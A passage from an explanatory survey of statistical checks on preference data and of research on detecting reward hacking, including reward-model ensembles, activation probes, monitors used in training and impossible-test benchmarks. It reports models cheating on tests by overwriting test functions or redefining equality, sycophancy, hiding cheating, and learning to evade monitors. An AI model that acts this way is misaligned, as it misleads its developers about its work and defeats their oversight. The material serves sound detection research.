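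Jerry Hausman's 1978 test applies when the analyst has a reason to trust one estimate more. It compares an efficient estimate, which is the most precise available if the model is right, with a robust one that stays valid even if a particular assumption fails. Suppose the desk trusts the credit choices regardless. The efficient estimate is then the pooled one, 0.623, with a standard error of 0.038. Because it already includes the credit choices, the variance of the gap is the difference between the two variances instead of their sum. The standard error of the gap is therefore √(0.06² − 0.038²) = 0.046, and the gap of 0.177 is again 3.8 standard errors. The desk now has grounds to keep 0.80 and discard the pooled value, but only to the extent that its reason for trusting the credit choices is sound.

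Economists often use Hausman's test to look for hidden causes. If the desk regresses customer satisfaction on reply time, the result may overstate the harm of delay, because difficult tickets take longer and annoy people. Staff rotas change reply times for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so an estimate that uses only the variation due to rotas avoids this bias. A large gap between the two estimates suggests the plain regression is wrong. Economists call the rota an *instrument*, and if the desk finds another, such as public holidays in the country where its staff work, it can also run the over-identification test.

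All these tests can wrongly pass when the estimates share a bias. Suppose the customers who mind waiting most hang up, and neither set of choices includes theirs. The two estimates might be 0.50 and 0.52 when the average over all customers is 0.90. The test passes because the two estimates differ by only about a quarter of a standard error.

### One score per reply

Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the noisily rational model with two options. It gives each reply one score, and the log-odds that a person prefers reply A to reply B equal the difference between their scores. The odds therefore multiply along a chain:

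odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

Three replies form three pairs but have only two independent score differences, which leaves one spare constraint. Ten replies form 45 pairs but have only nine independent differences, which leaves 36 spare constraints. A preference data set can therefore contradict the model in many ways.

Suppose the desk's staff compare each pair of three replies, A, B and C, 200 times. They choose A over B 80% of the time, or 4 to 1, and B over C 75% of the time, or 3 to 1. The model then implies that they choose A over C 92% of the time, or 12 to 1. If they choose A over C only 80% of the time, the log-odds from that direct comparison and the log-odds implied by the other two pairs differ by 3.7 standard errors.

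These choices are still transitive. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, at least half prefer A to C. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires the share who prefer A to C to be at least as large as each of the other two shares. The 80% here is just large enough. Bradley–Terry implies both conditions but is stricter than either, so a test for cycles can miss a violation of Bradley–Terry.

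A cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, is a more serious failure because no set of scores can even rank every pair the way the majority does. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. The paper also proves that, under what it calls mild assumptions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A single cycle in a large set may matter little, so a developer also needs to know how common cycles are.

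Failing to find a cycle is weak evidence that there is none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so a small sample will often pass. He reverses the hypotheses, and his test supports transitivity only when the data clearly rule out a cycle in every group of three items. The invented choices above would pass easily, with a statistic of 77 against a threshold of 4.23 at the 5% level. Toyoda has tried the test only in simulations, and it needs the same number of comparisons for every pair, which preference data sets for chatbots rarely have.

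### Testing Bradley–Terry on chatbot votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website that shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into one Bradley–Terry score per language model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reports a test on 15,001 decisive votes, covering 74 pairs among 32 language models. Fitting the scores means estimating 31 differences, which leaves at least 43 spare constraints. The test simulates the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores and measures how far the log-odds around closed loops of language models are from summing to zero. On the real votes, it rejects at the 1% level every model of the votes that gives each language model a single score.

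Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used a log of 1.8 million Arena votes to find where the Bradley–Terry model fails. For each pair of language models, they estimated the odds of one beating the other from head-to-head votes, and again from both models' results against shared opponents. The two estimates use different votes but should match if Bradley–Terry holds. They matched for unrelated models, where the slope of direct on implied log-odds was 0.99. The slope was 1.28 for two versions of the same model and 1.23 for two sizes from one generation. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models imply only 60.3%. The sampling error in the direct figure is about half a percentage point.

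This is likely because close relatives differ in only a few details, which makes the better answer easier to see. A newer set of votes showed the same pattern, but less clearly because it was a thirteenth of the size.

The error hardly affects the leaderboard. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, no model moved more than three ranks and no two related models swapped places. But a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one would get log-odds about 9% too close to zero, which represents even odds.

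It is unclear whether reward models have the same fault. An Arena score covers a language model's answers to all prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, so the failure on Arena could come from pooling prompts and voters. Bakshi and colleagues also examined human preferences between summaries. When the same system wrote both summaries, votes were 1.17 times as decisive as expected, but this did not appear in the training portion of the data alone.

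Single-score models usually also assume *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that adding an option does not change the odds between the others. In the classic counterexample, half of a city's commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the city adds an identical blue bus, the assumption implies that a third of commuters will choose each option, but the bus passengers would probably divide between the two buses.

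Votes between two answers cannot show whether a third answer would change the odds between them, so Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge sets of three. Some sets contained answers from two closely related models and one outsider. In others, the researchers replaced one of the related answers with an answer from an unrelated model of similar strength. This replacement should not have changed the odds of the outsider against the remaining related answer. The odds differed by 0.10 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16, because each related answer took votes mainly from the other. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average difference fell to 0.03 and the interval included zero. Much of the apparent failure may come from related models doing well on the same prompts.

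Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that correlations between people's tastes for different options cannot be learned from pairwise choices alone, but can be learned from choices of the best among three. A developer who collects only pairwise choices therefore lacks the evidence to test this part of the model.

When the data violate the Bradley–Terry model, the fit converges to the closest preferences the model can represent, much as a posterior over wrong hypotheses converges to the closest hypothesis. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the distance is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by how often the data include each pair. Two developers who ask the same people about different pairs can therefore end up with different rewards,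 just as the line fitted to the parabola depended on the range of x. This suggests another test in Hausman's style, fitting the reward model twice with different weights on the pairs and checking whether the scores agree.

This test would work poorly on synthetic data. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the Bradley–Terry model can represent the data exactly whenever the preferred and rejected replies to each prompt are drawn independently, for example from a strong and a weak text generator. Such data can pass every test in this family even if it contains no human preferences.

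### Context that the model cannot see

Totals can be inconsistent even when each person chooses consistently. The desk's percentages for A, B and C would arise if 55% of staff ranked the replies A, B, C, 25% ranked them A, C, B, and 20% ranked them B, C, A. Nobody in this example makes a mistake, but the model fails because it has no information about who made each choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced tests for *hidden context* in reward learning in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Hidden context is their term for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's inputs. They prove that when it is present, ordinary preference learning ranks options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. The top-ranked option can therefore differ from the one most people prefer. Suppose 55% of staff rank three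 replies A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. Most staff prefer A to either alternative, but A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 72.5%, so the learned reward ranks B first.

Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A spread that is wide compared with the differences between replies suggests hidden context. They tried this on a chatbot data set in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the mixture. A wide spread is only a warning sign, because careless raters can also cause it.

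*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for hidden rankings in the choices of seven language models. The models repeatedly compared pairs from sets of 50 items, on two tasks with correct answers and two on matters of opinion. For almost every combination of model and task, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the prompt wording and item order fixed. A mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings often predicted unseen pairs better than a single ranking.

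They also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, but did not run the transitivity test on those answers. A ranking that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the comparisons, and one that favors doctors and executives over them accounted for 26%. A reward model with one score per option would blend these two moral positions.

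A failed transitivity test does not always mean that several sets of values are present. One language model placed Denver third among 50 US cities by population in some of its inferred rankings and 41st in the dominant one, an inconsistency about a fact rather than a value. Gemma 4 31B failed the test on moral choices, but the mixture gave it only one ranking, so something else must explain that failure. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from correlated noise and have not independently validated the rankings they inferred.

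*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, rather than pairwise choices alone. Mixture models like the one above avoid this requirement by assuming a particular formula for each ranking. At the support desk, it would be simpler to log who made each choice, fit a reward for each team and test whether the rewards agree.

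Developers can also erase the evidence by accident. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a data pipeline that searches for cycles. The pipeline corrects or down-weights choices that contradict a reward model checked against human-verified labels. The paper reports that cycles cluster in the more subjective quarter of the data. Removing careless labels is sensible, but genuine disagreement between raters can look the same, and removing it makes the data appear to fit a single score. Developers should therefore run consistency tests on the raw choices before cleaning the data.

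### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Comparing judges' verdicts can reveal how accurate the judges are even if nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose three judges decide whether each ticket was solved, and about half of the tickets were. Suppose also that each judge is as accurate on solved tickets as on unsolved ones, and that the judges make errors independently. Let p₁ be the accuracy of judge 1, and let a₁₂ be the rate at which judges 1 and 2 agree minus the rate at which they disagree.

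Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, and disagree when exactly one is right. Subtracting the probabilities gives

a₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The same holds for the other pairs. Multiplying a₁₂ by a₁₃ and dividing by a₂₃ cancels the other two judges:

(2p₁ − 1)² = a₁₂ × a₁₃ / a₂₃.

If a₁₂ = 0.48, a₁₃ = 0.40 and a₂₃ = 0.30, the right-hand side is 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 = 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The corresponding formulas give 80% for judge 2 and 75% for judge 3. This assumes the judges do better than chance, because three judges who were wrong 90%, 80% and 75% of the time would agree with each other just as often. The estimates become unstable if a₂₃ is close to zero.

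Three judges provide three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies, so there is no spare constraint to test whether their errors are independent. A fourth judge brings the number of pairs to six, with four unknowns. If the errors are independent, then

a₁₂ × a₃₄ = a₁₃ × a₂₄ = a₁₄ × a₂₃.

With a fourth judge who is right 85% of the time, all three products equal 0.168. If judges 3 and 4 learned from the same examples and made many of the same mistakes, a₃₄ might be 0.60 instead of 0.35. The first product would then rise to 0.288 while the other two stayed at 0.168, and the mismatch would reveal the dependence.

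This test misses some kinds of dependence between judges. Suppose all four judges get the easy half of the tickets right, but each is independently right only 60% of the time on the other half. Every pair then has a = 0.52, so the three products are equal and the formula gives an accuracy of 86%, although the true accuracy is 80%. Measuring how often all four judges agree would help detect this. They agree on 58% of tickets, whereas independent judges with 86% accuracy would agree on only 55%.

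No statistic the desk computes from the judges' votes can reveal an error they all share. Suppose every judge treats a ticket as solved if it stayed closed, and this standard is right for 70% of solved problems and 70% of unsolved ones. A judge who applies it correctly 90% of the time is then right about whether the problem was solved only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). The formula would still give 90%, even with more judges who use the same standard. Only outside data, such as verdicts from customers, would expose the error. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness when their members learn from the same labels.

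## Detecting that a reward signal is being exploited

Consistency tests examine a fixed set of choices, but training changes the data. A system that optimises a reward searches for the outputs that score highest, including outputs unlike any the reward's designers considered. A small error in the reward can then dominate the system's behaviour. Reward-hacking detectors look for signs of this while the system trains or runs. They usually have to rely on the system's actions, scores and internal state, because if the intended goal were easy to measure, it would already be used as the reward.

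### Sudden drops in true reward

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of misspecified rewards. It defines nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game), and a true reward for each task to show when the proxy diverges from it. In five of the nine cases, larger policies trained on the proxy earned less true reward. In four of those, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain policy size.

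In one traffic task, the true reward included average commute time, but the proxy used average speed instead. Small policies let the cars they controlled merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp. The highway traffic no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the stopped cars made the average commute longer.

Anyone who had extrapolated from the smaller policies would have missed this change. In the other tasks, checking whether proxy and true reward were correlated would not have been much of a safeguard either, because Pan and colleagues found that the two were usually positively correlated, even for policies that hacked the proxy.

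### Distance from a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues then asked whether a detector could find the bad policies without seeing the true reward. They gave it a *trusted policy*, which people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector runs an unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measures the distance between the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. The anomaly score is either the average or the range of these distances over the run.

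One of the distances is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two sets of probabilities from their average. If the support desk's trusted assistant closes half of the tickets of a certain kind and asks a further question about the rest, a new version that closes 90% has a divergence of 0.10 from it, and so does a version that closes only 10%. The first may be hacking the reward for closures and the second may be more careful, but the divergence doesn't distinguish them.

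The test set contained 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. Each result below is an AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one. A detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 50%.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon divergence | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
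| Merging, only part of the road measured | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost omitted | 45.2% | 88.1% |

The Hellinger distance is another measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and the best detector varied so much that a user would need labelled examples to choose one.

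One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and left out ambiguous cases. Nobody can make this comparison for a deployed system whose true reward is unknown, and a detector would be most useful for the ambiguous policies. Choosing the trusted policy also requires outside information, since people have to decide that its behaviour is acceptable.

### Disagreement among reward models

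Developers can check for reward hacking with an *ensemble* of reward models. They train the models separately, score each output with all of them, and treat a wide spread of scores as a warning. The scores tend to differ most on outputs unlike the models' training data, which a policy that is hacking its reward may produce. This method requires neither a trusted policy nor examples of hacking.

Reward models trained on the same labels can share an error, just as judges with the same standard can. Their disagreement cannot reveal it, as a decomposition of the score from reward model i shows:

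scoreᵢ = true value + shared error + own errorᵢ.

Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the true value and the shared error, leaving only the difference between their own errors.

Suppose the support desk trains five reward models on its staff's choices. A garbled reply full of apologies might score 9, 2, 5, −1 and 6, and this wide disagreement is a clear warning. But if the staff's choices make short replies look better, all five models might score a curt, useless reply close to 8. Averaging the five scores would reduce the models' individual errors but not the error they share.

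Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) included an ensemble of several reward models among the defences they compared in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B against the ensemble's average score and measured sycophancy, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees.

| Training | Sycophancy | Cheating on programming tests |
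|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| One reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Retraining on examples where reward models disagree | 47.6% | 36.4% |

Averaging helped, but much of the hacking remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute the failures of the disagreement-based method in the last row to biases its reward models share from learning from the same data. The decomposition supports this explanation, although the experiment did not test it separately. Disagreement is also an ambiguous warning, because the models can disagree as much about an unusually good reply as about an exploit.

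### Signals inside the reward model

A reward model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, before it produces a score. Two replies can get the same score from very different activations, so Beigi and colleagues trained a small neural network called the Auditor. It takes the activations from the layer just before the score and outputs the probability that a reply is genuinely good.

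The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its genuine examples are replies that people preferred in the original comparisons, which the researchers also checked against measures of task quality. The exploits come from a second language model, the Hacker, which earns reward for getting high scores and for deceiving the Auditor. Some of the Hacker's replies may deserve their high scores, so the researchers select likely exploits with the formula

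S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's reply outscores the preferred reply, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected replies. C compares two directions in activation space, from the rejected reply to the Hacker's reply and from the rejected reply to the preferred one, and is 1 if they are the same. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker replies score 1, 2 and 4, G is 2. With C = 0.1, S is 1.8 and the Hacker's reply is a likely exploit. With C = 0.9, S is only 0.2.

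To test the Auditor, the researchers assembled 500 genuine replies and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model scored the two groups almost the same, averaging 0.91 for genuine replies and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21, and GPT-4, which was given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The activations therefore contained information about exploitation that was missing from the reward model's score.

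The Auditor had an average AUROC of 0.82 across sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on programming tests. Its accuracy depended on which replies were tested. Among high-scoring programming answers, it misclassified 5.6% of genuine answers and 5.2% of exploits. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.89 on the same answers, but the reported AUROC for programming is 0.84, so the two results must come from different test sets.

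The researchers then used the Auditor in training, multiplying each reward by a power of the Auditor's probability so that suspected exploits received little reward. Sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 36.4% and cheating to 18.4%, both lower than with any other method compared. An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detected excessive length, and one trained on excessive length detected sycophancy, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. AUROCs for transfer to or from programming were only 0.55 to 0.62, so an Auditor may miss an unfamiliar kind of hack.

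Labels for individual exploits mattered little during training. Replacing the formula with exploits verified by task measures gave an AUROC of 0.80, slightly below the formula's 0.82. The method still relies on the original preferences to define a good reply, so it may miss failures that come from the preference data itself, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. Predictive checks may miss these failures too.

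### Probes at deployment

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads the system's own activations rather than its reward model's. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) built one for the language model Qwen3.5-27B in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They used it only after training because a system trained against a probe may learn to evade it.

The data came from 103 transcripts of Qwen attempting programming tasks, including 42 successful hacks. Many of the tasks had deliberately wrong tests that a program could pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding answers to them. A second language model, GLM-5, marked passages of about a sentence each where Qwen was hacking and where it explicitly declined to hack.

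To build the probe, the researchers subtracted the average activations elsewhere in a transcript from those in its hacking passages, which gave them a direction. They computed a second direction the same way for passages where Qwen declined to hack, then took the difference between the two. Both kinds of passage tend to come late in Qwen's reasoning, shortly before it acts, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35. Without the last step, the probe might partly detect that Qwen was about to act.

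At each step, the probe measures how far the current activations lie in the hacking direction. If the value exceeds a threshold, the system subtracts the excess and leaves the other activations unchanged. Meek and colleagues report that this substantially reduced hacking without a comparable loss of ability, and that it also worked on tasks outside programming. They noticed that the probe's readings were volatile just before a hack and suggest that a brief spike may be a better warning than a high average. Monitoring was not their main aim, so this idea needs further study.

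The probe's standard for what counts as hacking comes from GLM-5, the judge. GLM-5's labels had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, which is the score a judge would get if it missed 22% of hacking passages and 22% of its flags were wrong. When a task's tests are faulty, a pass shows that the model cheated, without relying on the judge. In ordinary tasks the model may have passed without cheating, so the developer would have to rely on the judge's labels or ask people to check.

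### Dating the start of hacking

A language model can also read a system's outputs directly and look for signs of exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how accurately such a detector could find the training step at which hacking began. In rubric-based training, a language model scores each answer against written criteria, so the judge's biases become part of the reward. Wang and colleagues added a bias they could control:

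reward = judge's score + 0.5 if the answer contains the planted feature.

The feature was a particular word, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed layout. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained on instruction-following and health questions in eight settings and learned to exploit the feature in six.

Because the researchers had planted the bias, they could calculate the gap between the full reward and the judge's original score. They defined the start of hacking as the first step at which this gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both exceeded their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step as the reference.

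The detector was a language-model agent that could run its own code. It had access to the prompts, criteria, answers and total scores from each step, but not to which part of a score came from the planted feature. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a possible shortcut, counted how often the shortcut occurred and narrowed down when it began to spread. The researchers compared the detector with monitors that checked the reasoning behind individual answers for hacking.

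| Training run | Reference start (range) | Agent's estimate | Reasoning monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, word | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, word | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Health, blessing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

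The agent's errors total 120 steps over the six runs, and 82 of those come from the layout run, where hacking spread so slowly that the different thresholds gave dates up to 142 steps apart. General-purpose coding agents also found hacking in all six runs, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. The agent's main advantage seems to be that it compares answers over time, because a steady rise in answers that praise themselves is suspicious even if each one may look harmless alone.

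An ordinary benchmark can fail to show the same change. After the self-praise run on instructions, Qwen's score on a test of instruction-following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by another language model, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that some hacks may also raise the scores that the grading model gives.

All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so they do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. Each run also had only one planted bias, while a real judge may have many. The reference dates depend on knowing which part of the reward is wrong. Without that knowledge, as in an ordinary training run, the agent could still suggest a date, but nobody could calculate the reward gap to check it.

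### Planted hacks

If designers build a loophole into a task, a simple rule can detect whether a system uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues did this with 21 text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). They gave each language model a simulated file system with hidden loopholes. In some games, the files included the solution or a buggy copy of the game's code. In games against an opponent, the model could use the file system to read the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The software flagged any use of these loopholes without a judge.

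Twelve language models, including the since-superseded GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played three games repeatedly. On average, they used a planted loophole in 17.2% of runs. The rate was 34.8% for bugs but only 3.8% for inserting text into the opponent's view. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, yet it exploited bugs in 28% of runs. A model's low rate on one kind of hack is therefore poor evidence that it will avoid another.

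In further experiments with five of the models, making three of the games harder generally increased hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced the rate, but not to zero. In long runs of the word game Wordle, a model that had hacked once nearly always hacked again. A short evaluation that stops before the first hack could therefore underestimate how often a model hacks.

This method solves the labelling problem only for the planted loopholes. If a model exploits a bug the designers didn't know about, the rule doesn't flag it. The rule also counts every reading of the hidden solution as a hack, even if the model was only looking through the files. Planted loopholes are most useful for comparing systems or testing other detectors, because the correct labels are known. They can't establish that a support desk's real reward has no other loopholes.

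### Training against a monitor

A developer with a working detector may want to penalise whatever it flags. This makes the detector part of the reward, so training starts to select for its errors too. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and an answer could replace that function with its own. Without a monitor, the model learned to do this in all ten training runs.

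The researchers tried two monitors: a probe trained on other examples of deception and a larger language model acting as a judge. Each answer that a monitor flagged lost 3 points. In most runs, the model still learned to hack. Simulated monitors, which took the correct label and reversed it at random in a fixed share of cases, did at least as well as the real monitors even when they were less accurate.

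When hacking began, an honest attempt solved the problem about 35% of the time, so its average reward before penalties was 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. A successful hack earned 3.5. Wong and colleagues calculate the expected rewards under a 90%-accurate simulated monitor. The other rows apply the same calculation to a 70%-accurate simulated monitor and to the real monitors' error rates before training.

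| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language-model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The judge was 86% accurate, but it missed a third of hacks, so hacking earned about as much reward as honest work from the start. That is only part of the explanation, because the 70%-accurate simulated monitor made hacking even more attractive than the judge did and still performed at least as well. The simulated monitor's errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn, whereas the real monitors made systematic errors that the model could exploit.

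When monitored by the probe, Qwen first produced hacks whose text the probe already misjudged. Later its activations changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have with the original model's activations. When Qwen was monitored by the judge, its hacks came with more reassurance. Explanations after the code rose from 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs to 29%, and printed test results with labels rose from 5% to 21%. These features barely correlated with the judge's errors (around −0.03 each), so they account for little of the evasion by themselves.

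A second judge may not be a reliable safeguard, because different judges can share a weakness, as can reward models trained on the same labels. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, while that of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34% on the same answers. However, more capable judges held up better during training, even though all the judges had performed similarly on a test beforehand.

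A monitor can also raise fewer alarms because the system has stopped doing its task. In a few runs, Qwen began to give empty, garbled or trivial answers that the monitor did not flag. A falling alarm rate may therefore mean that hacking has stopped, that the system has learned to hide it or that the system no longer does the task. These experiments used a small model, but reward hacking may also affect real systems. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Wong and colleagues note that reward hacking is one suggested explanation.

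### Removing every confirmed hack

*Screening* is a gentler approach that drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. The system gets less information about what the monitor flags, so it has less chance to learn to evade the monitor. In the programming task, screening with the probe prevented the shift in activations, but in some runs the system still learned to hack using text that the probe misjudged.

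Wong and colleagues also screened with a monitor that had the correct labels and removed every confirmed hack, defined as an answer that replaced the test function, passed its own version of the tests and failed the real ones. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs, because answers that replaced the function but also solved the problem stayed in the training data, as did failed attempts to hack.

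The training method generates 16 answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose 3 of the 16 are confirmed hacks, 2 solve the problem but also replace the test function, 2 solve it honestly and 9 are wrong. Screening removes the 3 hacks. The 4 correct answers score 3.5 points each, while the average for the remaining 13 answers is about 1.4, so training reinforces all 4 equally. The model learns to replace the test function as part of a good answer. On a harder problem that it cannot solve, the same habit produces a hack. Screening removes that answer too but does not penalize it, so the model does not learn to stop replacing the function.

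The label was correct according to its definition, but it described the outcome of a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Flagging every answer that replaced the test function would have caught the behaviour, but a developer must already know about the exploit to write that rule.

Another option is to set the monitor's threshold low enough to catch borderline cases, though this also drops many good answers. Wong and colleagues did this in a medical task, where a flawed reward gave Qwen partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. On a test set, their probe flagged 75% of hacks at the lower threshold, along with 48% of other answers. Using this threshold with easier training questions cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training and reduced performance by only 1.2 points. They measured the improvement by having a language model compare Qwen's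 answers with doctors' replies to the same questions. A drop in the probe's alarms would not have been enough evidence, because Qwen could have caused the same drop by learning to evade the probe.

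## Whether language models notice that a task is flawed

A language model can read its instructions, its tests and its own work, so it might report a flawed task before anyone needs a detector. Suppose the support desk asks one to write a program that approves refunds. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days but one test expects the program to refuse a refund on day 20, the model has to notice that the instruction and the test contradict each other. If the policy depends on the customer's country, which the records omit, the model has to notice the missing premise. And if the manager says to "clear the tickets older than a month", the model has to notice that this could mean either answering them or closing them.

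A model that notices a flaw in a task must also report the flaw instead of producing something that passes. Suppose a program that passes every test earns one point in training, and a message explaining that the day-20 test is wrong earns nothing. A model that writes a special case for day 20 gets the point whether or not it understood the policy, and understanding the policy better does not increase the reward for sending the message.

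### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass tests that contradict their instructions. Its programming tasks come from LiveCodeBench, where a model writes a single function, and SWE-bench, where it fixes a bug in a real software project. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests. A "one-off" change replaces a correct expected result with a wrong one, such as f(2) = 5 instead of 4. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so f(2) would have to equal both 4 and 5. The researchers told the models to prioritize the specification over the tests, so a model that passes the altered tests has violated its instructions.

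GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which the prompt forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, which included redefining equality so that every comparison came out true and making a function count its calls so that it could return different answers to the same input. A model that writes a function to return 4 the first time and 5 the second has probably detected the contradiction.

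The prompt had a large effect, as did a way to hand the task back. These are the cheating rates on conflicting tasks:

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, loose prompt | 92% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, strict prompt | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, strict prompt | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench, strict prompt and an option to flag the task | 9% | 12% |

Both LiveCodeBench prompts included an instruction not to change the tests. The strict prompt also included instructions to examine the tests critically, and to stop and explain if any was inconsistent with the specification. GPT-5 could evidently find most of the contradictions, but it rarely acted on them without the strict prompt. The flag option let a model end its run by calling for a human. It reduced performance on the unaltered tasks relatively little, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the two OpenAI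 models.

A low cheating rate does not show that a model reports problems, because a model that tries honestly, fails and never mentions the faulty test also counts as not cheating. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but a model cannot report a contradiction in a test it cannot see. Pressure to pass also affects cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit after a failure, the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

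Newer models have not all improved. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of tests by the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20% with a prompt against hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model's rate of successful cheating during training was at or near the lowest of any recent Claude model. In contrast, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model also tried to hide its cheating. These tests used different tasks, so their percentages are not comparable across developers.

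### Missing premises and ambiguous requests

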